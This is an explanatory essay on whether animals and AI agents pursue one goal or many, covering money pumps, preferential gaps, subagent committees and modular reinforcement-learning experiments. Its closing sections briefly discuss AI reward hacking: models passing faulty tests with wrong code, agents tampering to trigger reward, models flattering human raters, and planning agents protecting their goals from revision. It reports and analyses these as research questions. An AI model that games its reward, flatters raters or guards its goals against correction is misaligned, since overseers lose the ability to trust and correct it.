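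There is little reason to expect natural selection to produce a fixed limit on acceptable risk. In the earlier feeding example, the largest acceptable risk was much higher for the hungry animal than for the sated one. That example ranked plans by expected offspring, which is an average, so the ranking satisfies independence. This reasoning depends on dangers striking animals independently of one another. If one bad winter could kill a whole lineage, average offspring might no longer be the right measure. An animal might still use a fixed limit as a simple rule, and a preference for tossing a coin over plan B would be a sign that it does.

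Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution violates completeness. They say there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better, because they live in different niches. They add that evolution doesn't maximise anything in such cases, because an organism only has to be viable. However, completeness concerns the preferences of one agent, and no grasshopper has to choose between living as a grasshopper and living as grass. A viability test also satisfies completeness, because it ranks every outcome as a pass or a fail, and ties count as indifference.

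### Writing the limit into the state

Perhaps a limit looks like a separate goal only because the description of the agent's state leaves something out. Bowling and colleagues make this argument about an agent that dislikes variation in its total. The agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it chooses the opposite of what it received, so its total is always 1. A reward can produce this behaviour if it depends on a record of the first step, but not otherwise.

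Recording the first step reproduces the best behaviour but not all the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent scores each option by its average total minus three times the variance. It prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0. But a coin toss between 1 and 0 has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0. Mixing both options equally with a certain 0 therefore reverses their order, so the agent violates independence however much it remembers.

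The reply changes the gazelle's goal. We could record how much risk the gazelle has taken so far and use a single reward function that penalises it heavily whenever the total goes above 0.1. But plan A would then break the limit whenever the gazelle carried it out, even if it had picked A by tossing a coin. The gazelle would therefore choose B and eat 4, while a gazelle that limits its average risk would toss the coin and expect to eat 5. Recording past risk in the state lets us limit the risk in each history, which is a different goal from limiting the average risk over all possible histories.

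### One number or a list of numbers

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, their reply to David Silver and his co-authors, Vamplew and colleagues argue that a weighted combination of objectives can't produce every sensible compromise. Suppose a gazelle can spend the day in one of three places:

| Place | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 10 | 0 |
| River | 0 | 10 |
| Marsh | 4 | 4 |

If food and water each get a weight of 0.5, the meadow and the river each score 5 and the marsh scores 4. If either one gets more weight, the place with the most of it scores even higher. So the marsh never has the highest score, although it may be the only place where the gazelle gets enough of both.

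This argument applies to weighted sums but not to scalars in general. The gazelle could score each place by the amount of food or water it gets there, whichever is smaller. The marsh would then score 4 and the others 0. To turn this score into a reward for each step, the gazelle has to keep track of how much it has eaten and drunk. If it has 3 units of food and 1 of water, another unit of water earns 1 and another unit of food earns nothing. The reward is a single number that depends on the body's condition, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model.

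Vamplew and colleagues give a better example: strict priorities. Suppose a gazelle always chooses the safer option and considers food only when two options are equally safe. The formula 1,000 × chance of survival + food doesn't capture this preference. If one option is safer by one chance in a million and the other offers a single extra mouthful, the formula gives the second option a higher score. With a larger weight on survival, the same error occurs at a smaller difference in risk. Strict priorities violate continuity because no amount of food makes up for any loss of safety, however small. In 1953 Melvin Hausner showed how to extend the theory to such preferences by dropping continuity and using several numbers instead of one.

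They also argue that one signal can't combine pain and hunger, because pain demands an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But one signal can do this if the penalty for pain is large immediately and the penalty for hunger grows slowly.

Silver and colleagues regard learning from several objectives as a special case of maximising one reward, and think that a solution to the general problem will cover it. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list with one entry. They are right that lists can express more. Bowling and colleagues cite Miura's proof that lists of Markov rewards can express goals that a single Markov reward can't, but add that any such goal violates at least one of the five conditions.

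But an agent with a list still needs a rule for choosing. If the rule meets the conditions, one number could replace the list when the agent chooses. If it doesn't, the agent has strict priorities, a limit like the gazelle's or some other unusual preference. Vamplew and colleagues themselves describe the agent as trying to maximise a "utility" that captures the trade-offs it wants. So for most goals, they are defending separate learning signals, not separate scales for choosing. Separate signals may still be useful, for instance when an agent's priorities change, but that advantage is practical, and measuring it takes learning experiments.

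### A utility function for any behaviour

An observer can also fit a utility function to the gazelle with the risk limit by giving 1 to every history in which the gazelle grazes near the lions after heads and stays home after tails, and 0 to every other history. The gazelle's behaviour then maximises expected utility.

The same trick works for any behaviour, because a utility function can assign 1 to the histories in which the agent does exactly what it does in each situation and 0 to the rest. A pig that roots at its coin maximises such a function, and so does a stone that lies still. If an animal acts at random, a function that assigns every history the same number will fit, because every action is then equally good. So the claim that an agent's behaviour maximises *some* utility function over whole histories can't be false.

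The theorems still have content, because they concern a full set of preferences. The invented function fits the gazelle's behavior but not its ranking of plans A and B with and without the coin toss. Researchers, however, usually see only a small part of an animal's ranking.

Requiring a Markov reward rules out less behaviour than one might expect. If an animal always does the same thing in the same state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for every other action makes its behaviour optimal. If the animal seems to act differently in the same state, an observer can add detail to the state until each state has only one action again.

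The claim becomes testable when researchers decide beforehand what the function may depend on and then, as in the exchange-rate test, use some choices to predict others. Suppose they allow only the amount of food, the amount of water and the risk of death. They can fit the function to the gazelle's choices in the meadow, then use it to predict how near a lion the gazelle will tolerate at the river. The predictions might be wrong, and the more choices the function predicts from a few fitted numbers, the more we learn about the gazelle.

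Philosophers face the same problem when they ask whether preferences are rational. Someone accused of having cyclic preferences can always answer that an apple after a pear is a different outcome from an apple after a plum. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. This limit on what counts as a different outcome comes from a theory of rationality, whereas a biologist would base it on what the animal can sense and what its body needs.

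### Paying for what one could have kept

So far, the gazelle with a risk limit is unusual but hasn't obviously made a mistake. The standard argument against it is that agents who break the conditions can end up worse off by their own standards. Philosophers call a scheme that exploits such an agent a *money pump*.

Gustafsson begins with a new professor in 1955 whose dean offers three contracts. A full professorship pays $5,000, an associate professorship $5,500 and an assistant professorship $6,000. The professor prefers the higher rank when the difference in pay is $500, but the higher pay when the difference is $1,000. So she prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. She starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to become an assistant professor, $20 to become an associate and $20 to become a full professor again, which leaves her with her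 original contract and $60 less.

She could avoid this by thinking ahead, since she would refuse the second trade if she saw where it led. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers and lets her know all of them in advance:

1. She can pay $20 to keep the full professorship, which ends the matter.
2. If she refuses, she can take the associate professorship, which also ends the matter.
3. If she refuses again, she chooses between the assistant and the full professorship.

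At the third step she would choose to be an assistant professor. She prefers being an associate professor to that, so she would take the associate professorship at the second step. Foreseeing this, she pays the $20 at the first step if being a full rather than an associate professor is worth at least that much to her. Yet she could have kept the full professorship without paying, by refusing twice and then choosing it. She loses the money despite her foresight because her preferences are circular.

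The gazelle with the risk limit can fall into a similar trap. Suppose it will go out to graze only if a coin lands heads, and can then choose plan A or plan B. Before the toss, it prefers A, which would give it 5 units of food on average at a risk of 0.1, to B, which would give it an average of only 2. But it can foresee that after heads it will prefer B, so it would give up 0.1 units of food beforehand to make B unavailable. It ends up with an average of 4.9 units at a risk of 0.1, when it could have had 5 at the same risk by choosing A after heads.

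The gazelle could avoid this loss by making a plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call being *resolute*. Gustafsson rejects this solution. For most of his book he assumes *decision-tree separability*, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, and he later defends it against people who favour resolute choice. A resolute gazelle violates the principle when it chooses A after heads, because its choice depends partly on the safe outcome that tails would have brought.

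### Options without a ranking

Missing preferences seem more common than circular preferences or risk limits. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which have no obvious common measure. Some writers on AI safety have claimed that "coherence theorems" rule out such gaps, because any agent that doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to end up with less of something it values and no more of anything else. The philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems they cite and reports in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of them supports this claim.

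Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links utility functions to the first four conditions but does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they show only that an agent's degrees of belief should follow the laws of probability, and they place no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem also involves losses, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Even Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, as Thornley points out, so completeness needs a separate argument.

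A small bonus can distinguish having no preference from being indifferent. If someone is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one makes them prefer it. But if they can't say whether they prefer a Fabergé egg or a long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may leave them just as undecided. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. They still have to take one, but taking the egg doesn't show that they value it more.

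In 1997, Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for gaps. Someone who owns the egg trades it for the album, since they don't prefer the egg. Then they trade the album for the same egg minus a dollar, since they don't prefer the album to that either. They have lost a dollar, but unlike the professor, they had no preference that required either trade. Thornley suggests never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down, a policy that always avoids the loss. Under this policy, an owner who has given up the egg refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album.

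This policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Such an agent would not go on to a second choice if every option there were worse than something it could have had at the first, so at least one acceptable option will still be available.

Gustafsson would object that Thornley's policy violates separability, because whether the owner may accept the egg minus a dollar depends on an earlier offer that is no longer open. He holds that it is irrational to care whether one could once have kept the egg without losing the dollar. But a money pump is supposed to show that an agent ends up worse off by its own preferences, and an agent that follows Thornley's policy doesn't, so Gustafsson has to rely on separability to call it irrational.

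Separability looks different in the two cases. The egg's owner only needs to remember what they gave up, and remembering it protects them from a loss, but the gazelle has to let a coin toss that might have gone the other way affect whether it faces the lions now. Someone could reasonably accept the owner's policy and still think the gazelle's goal is a mistake.

### Two subagents with a veto

Gaps can also arise when an agent has several parts that each want something different. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that changes its pizza order only by unanimous consent. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Both agree to add either topping to a plain pizza, or to add the second topping to a pizza that has only one. But the committee never swaps one topping for the other, because one member always objects.

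No utility function over pizzas describes this committee. If pepperoni and mushrooms had the same utility, the committee should switch from pepperoni to a slightly better mushroom pizza, but the pepperoni lover would still veto it. The committee never trades in a circle, though, so nobody can drain its money through simple swaps. Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind, with enough members, can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. He proposes that human behaviour, which seems to depend on past choices, is more like a committee's than a single utility maximiser's.

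A commenter on the essay pointed out that the committee lacks a utility function mainly because its decisions must be unanimous. Suppose the mushroom lover can retaliate by having the pepperoni removed. The committee then moves from pepperoni to plain, from plain to mushrooms and from mushrooms to both. This is a complete ranking that one utility function can represent, even though the two members still have different tastes. Wentworth agreed. Whether a utility function describes an agent therefore depends more on how its subagents settle disagreements than on how many subagents it has.

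Strict unanimity looks too rigid as a model of animals. If fear could veto any increase in danger, a starving gazelle would not take one step nearer to a lion for any amount of grass. The female mice in a strange male's territory did not behave that way, since they ate more when hungrier.

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind about the committee, after Nate Soares persuaded him that it does lose something. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) makes the case with two people, John and David, who value pizzas as follows:

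| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

Plain cheese is worth 0 to both John and David, and sausage is worth 4. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both would like to get from mushroom to pepperoni. They can sign a contract in which John gives up his veto over the first change and David gives up his over the second.

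Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and that they will get one offer, equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. With their vetoes, they end up with mushroom a quarter of the time, pepperoni a quarter of the time and anchovy half the time. This is worth 1.75 to John and 2.25 to David on average. With the contract, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, each half the time, which is worth 2 to John and 2.5 to David on average. The chance of anchovy is the same, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom, so both do better on average.

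The contract hurts David if three-quarters of the offers are pepperoni. He gives up too much anchovy, and his average falls from 2.375 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by leaving part of the contract to chance. If David has only a one-in-three chance of losing his veto, the result is again anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and each side gains 0.125. Wentworth and Lorell argue that subagents will keep making such deals until one utility function describes the group.

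They also list weaknesses in the argument. John and David have to agree on how likely each offer is. They look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is inconsistent unless someone else sets their preferences in advance. If they did look ahead while trading, they might accept a worse pizza to swap it for a better one later, and the contract would have to cover whole policies instead of single trades.

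Wentworth and Lorell's argument also depends on why a preference is missing. It is a good argument against vetoes, but a weaker one against an agent that just lacks a preference. John and David lose because they refuse every trade on which they disagree. A single agent with no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, can make both trades. It can reach pepperoni without signing anything or filling in its missing preferences, as long as it follows Thornley's policy and doesn't trade back down.

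Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution could have the same effect as a contract by shaping animals' preferences in advance. If fear and hunger each had a veto, a lineage in which a large enough meal overrode fear and a large enough danger overrode hunger might leave more descendants. But selection could only do this for choices that the animals' ancestors often faced. The grey jays with circular preferences over raisins have presumably never faced the kind of choices the dean offers.

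Even a perfect contract leaves John and David with different tastes. Under it, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, and one utility function describes all its choices. But John still prefers mushroom to anchovy, and David still prefers anchovy to pepperoni, so that function matches neither person's preferences.

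## Whether learning agents do better with separate objectives

Engineers can build a committee like John and David's, with one learner for each need, and compare it with an agent trained on a single combined reward. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues made this comparison in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), using simulated agents that had to keep four needs in balance.

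### Four needs on a grid

The agents lived on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful at a different corner of a ten-by-ten square. Each agent had an internal level for each resource. All four levels started at 0.5, and the agent had to raise them to a set point of 5 and keep them there. At each step it moved one square, gained whatever resources the new square held, and lost 0.004 from every level. It could see its own levels and the resources in the nine squares around it. The resources never ran out, but an agent that stayed in one corner would slowly run short of the other three. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were changing.

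One agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that uses Q-learning to estimate the value of each move. Its reward was the fall in overall drive under Keramati and Gutkin's formula. The other agent, the modular one, had four smaller networks. Each received the same input as the single network, but its reward depended on only one of the four levels. The modular agent added up the four networks' estimates for each move and chose the move with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

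The researchers measured how far the four levels were from their set points, on average, during the second half of each life. Learning agents usually start with random moves and make fewer of them over time. The single network did better the longer this random period lasted, up to 10,000 steps, the longest period tested. The length made little difference to the modular agent. Even when it made almost no random moves from the start, it matched or beat the best single networks. It also reached steady levels sooner.

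Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value the networks had never encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels close to their set points, but the single network's other levels drifted away and did not clearly recover.

Dulberg and colleagues think the modular agent explores without random moves because acting on one need also gives the other networks experience. When hunger takes the agent to the food corner, for example, the network for thirst learns about squares it would not have led the agent to. Their later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents also coped better as the number of needs grew. Its analysis suggests that they did so because of this built-in exploration and because each network can represent its own need more efficiently.

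### How much depends on the comparison

The two agents in the 2022 experiment had slightly different goals. The drive formula raised each deviation to the fourth power, added the results and took the square root. For one need, this gives the square of the deviation. The modular agent's four rewards therefore added up to the fall in the sum of the squared deviations, which differs from the single network's reward.

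This difference matters most in the test with the fixed level, which was 15 above its set point. Suppose another level is 2 short, the remaining two are at their set points, and the agent reduces the shortage from 2 to 1:

reward for the module: 2² − 1² = 3

reward for the single network: √(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴) ≈ 0.033

The fixed level made the single network's reward for the same improvement about ninety times smaller, although nothing the agent did could change that level. Both agents had to deal with a strange reading, but only the single network had to recover from it with such a weak learning signal. A fairer comparison would use a single network trained on the sum of the modules' rewards. The fixed level would then cancel out, since (15² + 2²) − (15² + 1²) is also 3. If that network failed too, it would be better evidence against using one network for several needs.

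The exploration result also depends on which single-reward agent is used for comparison. Random moves are a crude way to explore, and Singh and colleagues' simulated bird did far better once its single reward included a bonus for novelty. Separate needs can apparently encourage exploration as such a bonus does, but the experiment doesn't show that they work better. In other respects the comparison favoured the single network, because the researchers tuned the settings for it and then used the same ones for the modular agent.

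The result is limited as evidence about animals because of how the modular agent combined its needs. Its networks had separate learning signals, but it added their estimates and so compared its moves on one scale, much as Byrnes expects. Hamidi and Deacon cite the work of Dulberg's group in support of keeping objectives separate instead of collapsing them into one number, but the modular agent does collapse them when it chooses a move. Adding the estimates was also easy in this case because all four needs had the same set point, starting level and reward formula.

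### When adding estimates goes wrong

Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars had proposed this kind of agent in 2003, under the name *Q-decomposition*, and they found a flaw in it. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) traces the flaw to Q-learning, which corrects each estimate using the best estimate in the next state. For a module rewarded only for food, "best" means best for getting food. The module therefore learns as if it would control every later move, and it overestimates its future reward whenever another module will influence those moves.

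Buridan's ass shows what can happen. Suppose a donkey stands between food and water, each worth 10, and can have only one of them. It can also wait, which brings nothing now and leaves it where it is. With γ at 0.9, the modules arrive at these estimates:

| Move | Food module | Water module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the food | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go to the water | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 18 |

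Each module values waiting at 9 because its estimate assumes the donkey will go toward that module's goal at the next step. The donkey can't go both ways, but it adds the two estimates and waits. At the next step the totals are the same, so it keeps waiting and starves. A single learner rewarded for both food and water would value waiting at 9 and going either way at 10, so it would go.

Russell and Zimdars's solution was to train the modules with a method called Sarsa. It replaces the best estimate in the next state with the estimate for whatever the agent actually does there:

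new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × estimate for the next action taken − old estimate)

While the donkey keeps waiting, each module lowers its estimate for waiting from 9 towards 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and eventually towards 0. Once the two estimates add up to less than 10, the donkey goes to the food or the water. If it goes to the food and keeps doing so, waiting is worth 9 to the food module, which would get its 10 one step late, and nothing to the water module. The total of 9 is less than the 10 from going straight to the food, so the donkey has no reason to go back to waiting.

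Simpkins and Isbell note that agents built this way learn the best overall behaviour as long as the modules' rewards are on comparable scales. This is because, for any given way of behaving, an agent's expected food plus its expected water equals its expected total of the two. The repaired agent therefore has the same goal as a single learner rewarded for food plus water and ends up with the same values, though it may learn them faster.

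Separating objectives can greatly reduce the number of situations an agent has to learn about. Simpkins and Isbell describe a rabbit on a five-by-five grid that has to find food and avoid a wolf. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any of 25 squares, which makes 25³ = 15,625 possible situations. A module that tracks only the rabbit and the food has just 25² = 625 situations to learn about, as does one that tracks only the rabbit and the wolf. Dulberg's modules didn't start with this advantage, because each of them received all four levels and resources as input and had to learn what to ignore.

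Dulberg's modules used Q-learning, so they could have made the donkey's mistake, but they did well. Their low discount factor of 0.5 may have helped. In the donkey's case, it would make waiting worth 5 to each module, and the total of 10 would be no better than going to the food. The agent's levels also kept falling if it moved back and forth between corners, which would strengthen one need or another. It is therefore uncertain whether the same design would do as well on a task where early moves have to prepare for rewards many steps away.

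### Modules that use different scales

Modules that predict future rewards correctly may still measure them in different units. Suppose the rabbit's food module rates a step towards the food 3 points higher than a step back, and its wolf module rates the step back 1 point higher. The rabbit adds up the ratings and goes forward. If a programmer then multiplies all the wolf module's rewards by 10, that module still ranks the moves in the same order, but it now rates the step back 10 points higher, so the rabbit retreats.

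Simpkins and Isbell tested an agent that added its modules' estimates. It learned to balance food and safety when the modules' rewards were on similar scales. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, the agent's score settled at a lower level.

One might hope to find a better rule that ignores the units. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) showed that the problem is the same as one that economists had already found in voting. They asked for a rule with five properties:

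- It works for any set of modules.
- If every module prefers one action to another, the agent does too.
- The agent's preference between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- Multiplying one module's estimates by a constant changes nothing.
- No single module always gets its way.

When there are three or more actions, no rule has all five. Majority voting illustrates the problem. Suppose hunger ranks the meadow first, the river second and the hill third. Thirst ranks them river, hill, meadow, and fear ranks them hill, meadow, river. Two motives prefer the meadow to the river, two prefer the river to the hill, and two prefer the hill to the meadow, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

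Adding estimates avoids the circle by giving up the fourth property. This may matter very little for an animal. The theorem is a serious obstacle when people write the modules independently, because nobody has matched their units. But an animal's hunger and fear come from the same genome, and selection can adjust their strengths together. If fear is ten times too strong, the animal starves and leaves fewer descendants. Simpkins and Isbell make a similar observation about earlier engineering work, where a single team wrote all the modules and gave them comparable rewards.

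Bhat and colleagues proposed giving up the last property. A special module, a "benevolent dictator", would schedule the others without comparing their preferences. They didn't specify how it would decide, so Simpkins and Isbell built one that learns which module to follow in each situation. This arbitrator earns a reward of 1 when the rabbit finds food, 0.5 for a step in which the rabbit avoids the wolf without eating, and 0 when the wolf catches it. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by 10 no longer made any difference, because the arbitrator doesn't use the modules' estimates.

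The arbitrator had an advantage in this experiment because its reward was also the score that the researchers used to compare the agents. It also restores a single objective. The modules have separate goals, food and safety, but the arbitrator decides when to follow them based on a single measure of how well the rabbit is doing, like Sripada's common currency for comparing systems.

### Bidding for control

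Other engineers let the modules compete directly. In the 1990s Mark Humphrys simulated a creature with modules called "Food" and "Hide", and the creature carried out the action of whichever module put the highest weight on having its action chosen. "Food" usually won when the creature was carrying nothing, and "Hide" when it was carrying food, so the creature fetched food and took it to shelter, although nobody had programmed that sequence.

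This is close to Miller's idea that the stronger motive takes control, but unlike adding, it can miss the option with the highest total. Suppose a meadow offers 10 units of food, a river 10 units of water, and a marsh 6 units of each. The marsh has the highest total, but a hunger module would select the meadow and a thirst module the river. Whichever module takes control, the animal never goes to the marsh.

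A recent version uses an auction. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) describes a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. Requests for food appear at any time and lapse if the cat wanders off. Each request gets its own module, and the modules bid for control of the robot at regular intervals. The highest bidder steers it for a fixed number of steps.

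To stop modules from always bidding the maximum, Shabadi and Mallik charge them a fraction of their bids, deducted from their reward. Suppose the fee is 0.1 per unit bid. One module expects a reward of 8 if it wins and 3 if it loses, so it gains 5 from control. A second module gains 2. The second module won't bid more than 20, because the fee would exceed its gain. The first can bid 21 and still gain 2.9 after the fee of 2.1. Shabadi and Mallik prove that when only the winner is charged, the module with the most to gain from control wins in any stable set of non-random bids, provided that the maximum bid is high enough and the module's gain exceeds every other module's by more than the fee for one unit.

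Each module bids according to what it would lose by not being in control, which is more sensible than always letting the strongest need win. If two hungry cats are sitting side by side, the robot will approach both whichever module wins, so both modules bid low even though both needs are urgent.

On a grid version of the shelter and two Atari games, *Assault* and *Air Raid*, the auction did substantially better than single networks trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. It could also handle more objectives than it was trained on. Part of its advantage may be that its modules are easier to guide. Each module can earn a small reward for every step towards its own cat, but for a single network, a step towards one cat may be a step away from another. Shabadi and Mallik tried several combined rewards of this kind on the single networks, which still did worse than the auction.

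The auction still needs a common scale. If one module received ten times as much reward for feeding its cat, control would be worth ten times as much to it and it could outbid the others. Shabadi and Mallik avoid this problem by using objectives of the same kind, often with identical copies of one module. Modules for different kinds of objectives, such as hunger and fear, would need another way to make their bids comparable.

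The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also cites results suggesting that modular homeostatic agents are more efficient in complex environments. Together with the auction, these results make it fairly likely that separate learners help when an agent has many needs or when its needs change. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from separation itself rather than from denser rewards, better exploration or a weak comparison agent.

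### Easier learning or a different goal

Each of these experiments judged its agents by a single number. Dulberg and colleagues added up deviations from the set points, Simpkins and Isbell used a score, and Shabadi and Mallik added up the rewards for all the objectives. A single reward can express any of these goals if the agent's state includes the necessary information. Separate objectives could therefore do better only by making the goal easier to learn.

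That is still an important advantage, because an agent can fail to learn the intended behaviour from a reward that is right in principle. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), an agent received a capped reward for satisfying its needs and could also trigger that reward by tampering, which did nothing for its task. The optimal policy was to tamper once or twice and then solve the task, but agents trained with PPO failed to learn the task. An animal with one short life needs a fast learning signal even more.

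Separate learning also helps when priorities change. *Scalar reward is not enough* describes agents that pursue their current goal while learning how to pursue other goals, so they can switch at once, like the animal that went from the thicket to the stream when it became thirsty. This benefit, too, concerns learning, since a single reward that depends on thirst can describe the same behaviour.

Objectives can also add up to a different goal, for example if they discount the future at different rates. Suppose a person gets 2 points of pleasure from each day of play and discounts them by half for each day of delay. Each day of work is worth 1 point, which the person discounts by only a tenth a day. Once they start working, they have to continue. The totals are:

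work from today: 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10

play today and work from tomorrow: 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11

play every day: 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4

The person plays today and means to start work tomorrow. The next day the sums are the same, so they play again, and they end up with the plan they ranked lowest. A single reward with one discount factor can produce this ranking day after day only if the reward also depends on how often the person has already played. Keeping the two objectives separate gives this person a goal that a simpler agent couldn't have, but it is hard to see that as an improvement.

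A limit on average risk would be a better test than Dulberg's grid of whether a different goal can be useful. Under such a limit, the gazelle does best by tossing a coin to decide whether to graze near the lions or stay at home, and it can't learn to do this from any fixed penalty for risk. A simulated gazelle that learned about food and risk separately could raise the penalty whenever its average risk over many simulated lives went above the limit of 0.1, and lower it whenever the average fell below. It would graze near the lions about half the time and eat 5 units of food on average. More training would not help a gazelle with a fixed penalty, whereas on Dulberg's grid a better reward or better exploration might have let the single network catch up.

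## What training gives an AI system, one goal or many

An engineer who writes the reward for a simulated gazelle knows what goal it should have, but nobody writes down the goals of a language model, the kind of AI system that answers questions and writes computer code. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. They then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends, for example, on whether people like its answers or whether its code passes tests. They also choose which trained models to release, which adds a selection criterion. Each reward is a single number, however many things the developers care about, but this does not determine what goals the trained model has.

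### The reward and what it leaves behind

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 whenever its program passes a set of tests. After training, it might aim to pass tests, aim to write programs that work, or have no general aim, only many habits that tend to produce good code. As long as the tests are sound, all of these earn the same reward, so we can't tell from the reward which one training produced. A faulty test that only a wrong program can pass would help tell them apart, because a model that aims to pass tests would write the wrong program and one that aims to write working programs would not. A model with only habits might do either.

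David Silver and his co-authors claimed in 2021 that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence. Their claim was about how a machine could acquire its abilities, and an agent could acquire all of them this way and still aim at something other than reward. Alex Turner made this point about AI in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". He argues that the agent, like the baby that wants juice, need not want the reward or even represent it.

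If Turner is right, training on one reward can give a model many goals, because the reward strengthens different tendencies in different situations. But his argument doesn't rule out a model that aims at reward. If working out how the reward is calculated leads to higher reward during training, training will strengthen that tendency too.

### Whether capable agents end up with one goal

Some researchers expect capable AI systems to end up pursuing one consistent objective, whatever goals training first gives them. An agent with clashing preferences can end up worse off by its own standards, as the professor with three contracts did. The agent might remove the clashes by reflecting on its choices, or a training process that penalizes such losses might remove them. An agent that plans ahead also has a reason to keep its goals, since one that wants to cure cancer is more likely to succeed if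 it still wants to next year.

Neither step reduces the number of goals. An agent that wants to cure cancer and prove theorems would protect both goals and decide how much of one to give up for the other. It would then have one utility function with two terms. The argument therefore implies that an agent's goals would become consistent, but not fewer. Training would make them consistent only in the kinds of choices where conflicts between them had reduced the agent's reward.

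In a 2022 essay, "why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?", the blogger nostalgebraist questioned the assumption that an AGI (an AI with abilities as general as a person's) will have a fixed goal. On that assumption, the goal is separate from the rest of the system, which pursues it but never revises it. People are the most capable agents we know, and they revise their goals as they think and learn.

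*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. It argues that preferences leave out much of what human values contain, and that a utility function ignores values that people can't compare. It proposes that an AI follow standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, instead of matching someone's preferences. If those standards forbade lying whatever the benefit, they would give honesty strict priority and violate the continuity condition.

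### Why people may be a poor guide

Steven Byrnes thinks the human example is misleading. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he asks why people don't usually pursue their goals ruthlessly. He thinks the reason is one inborn reward, which he calls Approval Reward. It makes us feel good when someone we are paying attention to is pleased with us, or when we only imagine that they would be. He finds two other explanations, evolved specialised motives and shard theory, unsatisfying.

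Because this reward responds to thoughts, it can make a person want to have admirable desires. Someone who wants sweets may wish they didn't, because they imagine what their friends would think. An ordinary planning agent has no reason to wish this, since wanting sweets helps it get them. Byrnes explains patience in the same way. In his view, someone who saves for three months to buy a car is already enjoying their pride in the plan, even though they seem to be giving up pleasure now for pleasure later.

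Byrnes expects a future AI based on reinforcement learning to lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately build it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. Secretly rewarding a robot whenever it follows the rules would not be enough, he says, because the robot would learn to want people to *notice* it following them. Language models show some of the behaviour he attributes to Approval Reward, because they imitate people. He takes no position on whether this will last as they become more capable, since he doesn't expect them to lead to AGI.

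Byrnes's argument weakens the inference from people to AI, but it relies on a brain circuit whose details are still hypothetical. People might also revise their goals for reasons that have little to do with approval, such as finding out that a career they wanted is dull. Byrnes allows for an AI with more than one goal. He says it might feel torn between conflicting desires, and he expects it to protect them all.

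### What animals' motives imply for AI

Because evolution rarely builds simple reward functions, Miller doubts that a simple master utility function could keep an AI's behaviour in line with what people want. He would divide the problem into parts, such as defending the AI against cyber-attacks, getting it to share energy and computing resources, and making a household robot care well for children.

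This inference holds only to the extent that engineers face the same difficulties as evolution did. Poor cues and slow learning, two of Miller's reasons why brains don't pursue fitness directly, are smaller obstacles for engineers. A training process can run a thousand copies of an AI, pool their results and adjust them all at once, which animals can't do. It can also expose an agent to a simulated hawk a million times before the agent meets a real one. Random damage, another of Miller's reasons, matters less when engineers can store a working copy.

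Engineers have no such advantage against manipulation and reward hacking. If people's ratings set the reward, a model can raise it by flattering them, and a more capable model may flatter more skilfully. Some results are also hard to measure during training. A developer can check within seconds whether a program runs, but not whether today's advice will leave someone better off in ten years. Training then has to use a rating as a proxy for the real result, much as an animal relies on nausea because it can't measure its own fitness.

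Miller's lesson therefore applies only weakly to tasks like programming and chess, but more strongly to tasks like giving advice, where several stand-ins may be safer than one because each can reveal errors in the others. Even then, developers could add the stand-ins together into a single reward.

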